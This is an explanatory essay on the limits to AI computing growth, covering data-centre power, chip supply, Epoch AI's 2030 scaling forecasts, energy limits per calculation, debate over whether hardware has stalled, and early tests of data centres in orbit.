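The Sun emits about 19 trillion times as much energy as people use. If energy use doubled every year, it would match the Sun's output in 44 years. Further growth would require other stars, and the speed of light limits how quickly anyone could reach them. If stars are evenly spread, growth at rate g becomes impossible once the occupied region has a radius of 3c/g, where c is the speed of light. With yearly doubling, that radius is 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

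## How much computing can be built?

Companies have to wait for grid connections, gas turbines, advanced chips and memory, and these delays limit AI long before the Sun's output could. The delays matter even for a singularity driven by better software, because the number of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run.

### What AI companies are waiting for

Analysts often measure AI computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It was planned to have 1.1 million H100 equivalents from July. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent as much computing as Colossus 2, roughly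 the same as the American data centre that was the largest in August 2024.

| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Computing at the largest data centre | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 10 months |

The growth in chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, is slower than the roughly sixfold rise of 2023, Epoch AI reports.

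The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts (GW) of power in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI put the figure in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State. The International Energy Agency expects data centres of all kinds to use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as now, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*. That is an average of 114 GW, or about 3 per cent of the electricity the world generates today.

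In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the company to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects that year, more than six times as much as in 2022, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). In June Epoch AI found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together soon spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so nervous investors could slow the expansion before any physical shortage did. A separate analysis of Anthropic's plans suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

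Power is harder to get than to pay for. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that H100 chips cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they draw, while building a gas power station costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt. But new power stations in the United States had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers could take two years to arrive, and transmission lines about ten years to complete. A company can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, but Handmer pointed out that gas turbines are also hard to get.

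Neighbours and other electricity customers also object to data centres. Rural communities across the United States are fighting to keep AI data centres away, and many of the buildings strain local water supplies, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* When Amazon wanted 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. A developer that meets resistance can usually try another site after some delay, but moving doesn't help if every site is waiting for the same transformers.

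Chip supply depends on a few companies. In 2024 the main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type placed beside the processor. Manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. The lithography machines that print chips limited supply less, because Nvidia's H100s used only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

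AI's share of advanced wafers could rise from 5 per cent to half in about four and a half years, or by late 2028, if production of AI chips doubles every year and production of advanced wafers grows by 20 per cent a year. Both rates are at the top of Epoch AI's ranges. Chipmakers would need many more extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Demand may exceed supply sooner. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* warned of a possible shortage because use of AI seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to run it.

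### A forecast from 2024, checked in 2026

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, asked whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year. On that trend, a training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

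| Constraint | Calculations in the largest run | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Power, drawing on many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

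The power estimate starts with Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training needed 27 megawatts. A training run on trend in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. But chips would be about four times as efficient, calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve the power needed, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a roughly 200-fold rise in power, to about 6 GW. The forecast was that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and that a company could get more by linking several.

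So far, power has grown faster than that forecast required. Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW in September 2026. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 5 GW around September 2028. Later estimates of the largest systems' power needs have also tended to be higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. If its trends continued to June 2030, the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

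The chip forecast also looks likely to hold. Epoch AI estimated that one company would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents for a training run that kept to the trend, and that it could secure at most a fifth of the world's supply, so manufacturers would have to provide about 100 million. They had sold more than 15 million by January 2026. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028. If it grew by only 60 per cent a year, it would reach 100 million by early 2030.

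But the supply of computing has been growing more slowly than the amount used for the largest training runs, which has risen fourfold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would grow 1.6-fold each year, or about fourfold in three years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of AI computing in 2025, so they could raise their combined share three- to fivefold at most. A developer could also train for longer or move chips from serving customers to training, though customers help to pay for the chips. Training computing could therefore keep growing fourfold a year until about 2029 before the total supply had to grow faster.

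Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its data, so using all of that text would allow about 900 times as much computing. That is a little short of what the trend implies for 2030, which is why the higher estimates also count images and video. Those estimates leave out synthetic data, which AI models produce.

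Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, used synthetic data to train a coding agent. His team picked random functions in working software and told a larger model to find a bug near each one. There was usually no bug, but the model made other sensible improvements, and the team used recordings of its work as training data. Dettmers says the resulting agent can match or beat the larger model on the software it trained on. This shows how cheaply developers can produce useful data for programming, but not whether they can do the same in fields where errors are harder to spot.

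Latency, the delay between one training step and the next, limits how large a training run can be. A model processes data in batches and is updated after each one. Adding chips allows larger batches, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns. If data centres on a fibre loop 11,000 kilometres long had to exchange results after each batch, every exchange would take 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run could include at most 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is still enough for a run 300 times as large as the trend projects for 2030. Delays between chips inside a data centre set a tighter limit, but training runs are not yet close to that limit either.

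Construction time may become a bigger problem than any of the four. Colossus, SpaceX's earlier site, took only 122 days to build, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer. It cited Meta's Hyperion, which was then expected to take four to five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030. Construction times have not grown that much so far. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

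Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still finds growth to 2030 feasible. It lists investors changing their minds, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also says automated research could move growth off its trend.

### The least energy a calculation can take

If power is scarce, companies can get more computing from chips that use less energy per calculation. Physics sets a minimum for ordinary computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

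E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 K, close to room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One arithmetic operation erases many bits, so a chip's energy per operation should be compared with the minimum for erasing that many bits, not the minimum for one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, point out that an operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and leaves 8. They add a little for intermediate steps and assume that each operation erases 10 bits, which makes the minimum 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation.

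An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second on 700 watts:

700 / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

That is about 12 million times the minimum. Davidson and colleagues start from a chip about three and a half times as efficient, which leaves room for a roughly 3-million-fold improvement.

Both figures probably overstate what conventional chips could achieve. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. If each operation erased 1,000 bits instead of 10, the H100 would use only about 120,000 times the minimum energy. A circuit would also have to run very slowly to approach Landauer's limit. Reversible computers could go below the limit because they keep enough information to run each step backwards, so they don't have to erase bits. But engineers have built only small prototypes.

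Today's silicon chips will run out of improvements much sooner. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that they could become about 200 times as efficient. Efficiency rose by 28 per cent a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would take about 21 years to reach the limit, so it would not stop an explosion that began in the next few years. If AI designers improved chips ten times as fast, they would reach the limit in about two years.

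These comparisons count only arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it has time for roughly 600 operations on each byte. When a language model produces one token for one user, it needs only about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition. Unless the chip served hundreds of users at once, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory, and faster arithmetic would not help.

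### Dettmers's argument that hardware has stopped improving

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers's case against further progress centers on the movement of data. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but information still has to travel from memory to where the chip uses it, and the resources needed to move it rise with the square of the distance. Memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area. Designers could easily add more arithmetic units, he says, but could not supply them with data.

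Dettmers believes graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, stopped getting better value for money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that each work only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and numbers stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 cut the size of each number by three quarters, but his own research suggests that further changes would either save memory and reduce speed, or increase speed and use more memory. He expects improvements in how chips are connected within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

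Finally, Dettmers argues that without better GPUs, companies' costs will rise exponentially. Like Thorstad, he holds that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs kept improving, they supplied much of that increase, so costs rose only gradually. He therefore expected scaling to last one or two more years.

He does not dismiss present AI, and a month later he advised readers to have AI agents write more than 90 per cent of their code and text. His definition of AGI also includes economically useful physical work, so part of his conclusion is about robots. He compares the limits of chips with those of the human brain, which he thinks could not be larger because a pregnant woman could not feed it. That may explain the size of human brains, but the same limit does not apply to data centres, which can draw a gigawatt.

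Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers use existing chips far below their capacity. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to bring the next tenfold improvement, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Fu is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells AI computing, so he has a commercial interest in this view. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he added that today's models give little indication of what the newest chips can do, because developers trained them on older ones.

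Evidence from 2026 mostly favours Fu. Computing at the largest data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year and its power capacity about 2.3-fold, so each watt provides about 40 per cent more computing every year. This is a rough comparison over two years, but the gain would be hard to explain if hardware had stopped improving. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing grew 2.6-fold, so agents evidently benefit from more than additional computing power, as both men would expect.

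Dettmers was more accurate about cost. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. That growth can't last long, because it would take Anthropic's annual spending past $2 trillion in about three years. Dettmers also predicted that scaling would end by December 2027, so it is too early to call that prediction wrong.

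### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, leaving aside regulation, cost and other human obstacles. They call their paper a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ times, with a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ |
| Better chips, silicon only | About 200 times |
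| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | About 10⁶ times |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | About 300,000 times |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | About a billion times more than on Earth |

Multiplying the rows shows how far each kind of intelligence explosion could go. Software alone could raise effective compute 10¹³-fold, equal to about 13 years of progress at the recent growth rate of roughly tenfold a year. Better chips would bring the total to 10¹⁹, and building more chips would raise it to 10²⁴ on Earth, or 10³³ with all the Sun's energy. The software row is the largest and the least certain, since its range spans a factor of 100 million.

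The estimate for chip production has two parts. Davidson and colleagues reckoned that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. They then assumed that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now:

100 × 3,000 = 300,000

The first part needs updating. At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips needed about 10 GW, and world electricity generation averaged roughly 3,600 GW, so AI's share was about 0.28 per cent if the chips ran at full power. Raising that share to between 10 and 30 per cent would be a 36- to 108-fold increase, which brings the total to between 110,000 and 320,000. At 20 GW, which AI may already have passed, the total would be half as large, because AI would have used up one of the doublings available below the same ceiling.

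The second part is more doubtful because of the waste heat and the land needed. A 300,000-fold rise from 10 gigawatts would give AI 3,000 terawatts. Generating that much power with the thin solar film in Binder's design would mean covering about half of the world's land. If people gave up a twentieth of the land and AI received half of the power, AI would get 150 terawatts, or 15,000 times as much as at the end of 2025. This more realistic ceiling for Earth is a twentieth of the original estimate, but AI's power use could still double every ten months for more than 11 years before reaching it.

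### What companies have tested in orbit

Several companies want to run data centres in orbit on nearly constant sunlight, but they have so far tested only very small machines.

In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100, which ran a version of Google's Gemma language model and trained a small model in orbit. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips. Scripps News reports that the four chips together have about the computing power of one server. At its planned size, Colossus 2 would be equivalent to almost 140,000 servers with eight H100s each.

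Google had already exposed its chips to as much radiation as they would receive in five years in space. Radiation sometimes flipped a bit from 0 to 1 or back, but restarting the chips usually corrected the errors. Heat is a bigger problem. A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it needs radiator panels to release the heat into space. Google's chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must cool down, and the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite.

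Larger satellites would need very large radiators. A surface at 60 °C radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre, by the same law that governs how Earth loses heat. A data centre that used 1 GW would therefore need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiator, even if both sides faced empty space. Starcloud hopes eventually to build a 5 GW data centre with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometres long and wide, according to *Powerful NVIDIA chip launching to orbit next month*.

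The next tests are also modest. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 and connect them with lasers, since an orbital data centre would consist of many satellites flying close together. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals an all-new Kyber Galaxy space data center AI system* reports that Nvidia has designed a liquid-cooled 72-GPU system, which SpaceX is due to launch the same year. Another start-up, Cowboy Space, has a satellite in orbit to test sending solar power to Earth by laser and plans a rocket that would carry five racks of Nvidia chips, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*. SpaceX has applied for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites and says it could begin launching them in 2028.

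Whether data centres in orbit can compete with those on the ground depends mainly on the cost of launches and repairs. Elon Musk has claimed that AI computing could become cheaper in space than on Earth within three years, which critics call optimistic. Free sunlight saves little, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Satellites also need the same scarce chips and memory as data centres on Earth, and a chip that fails in orbit is hard to replace.
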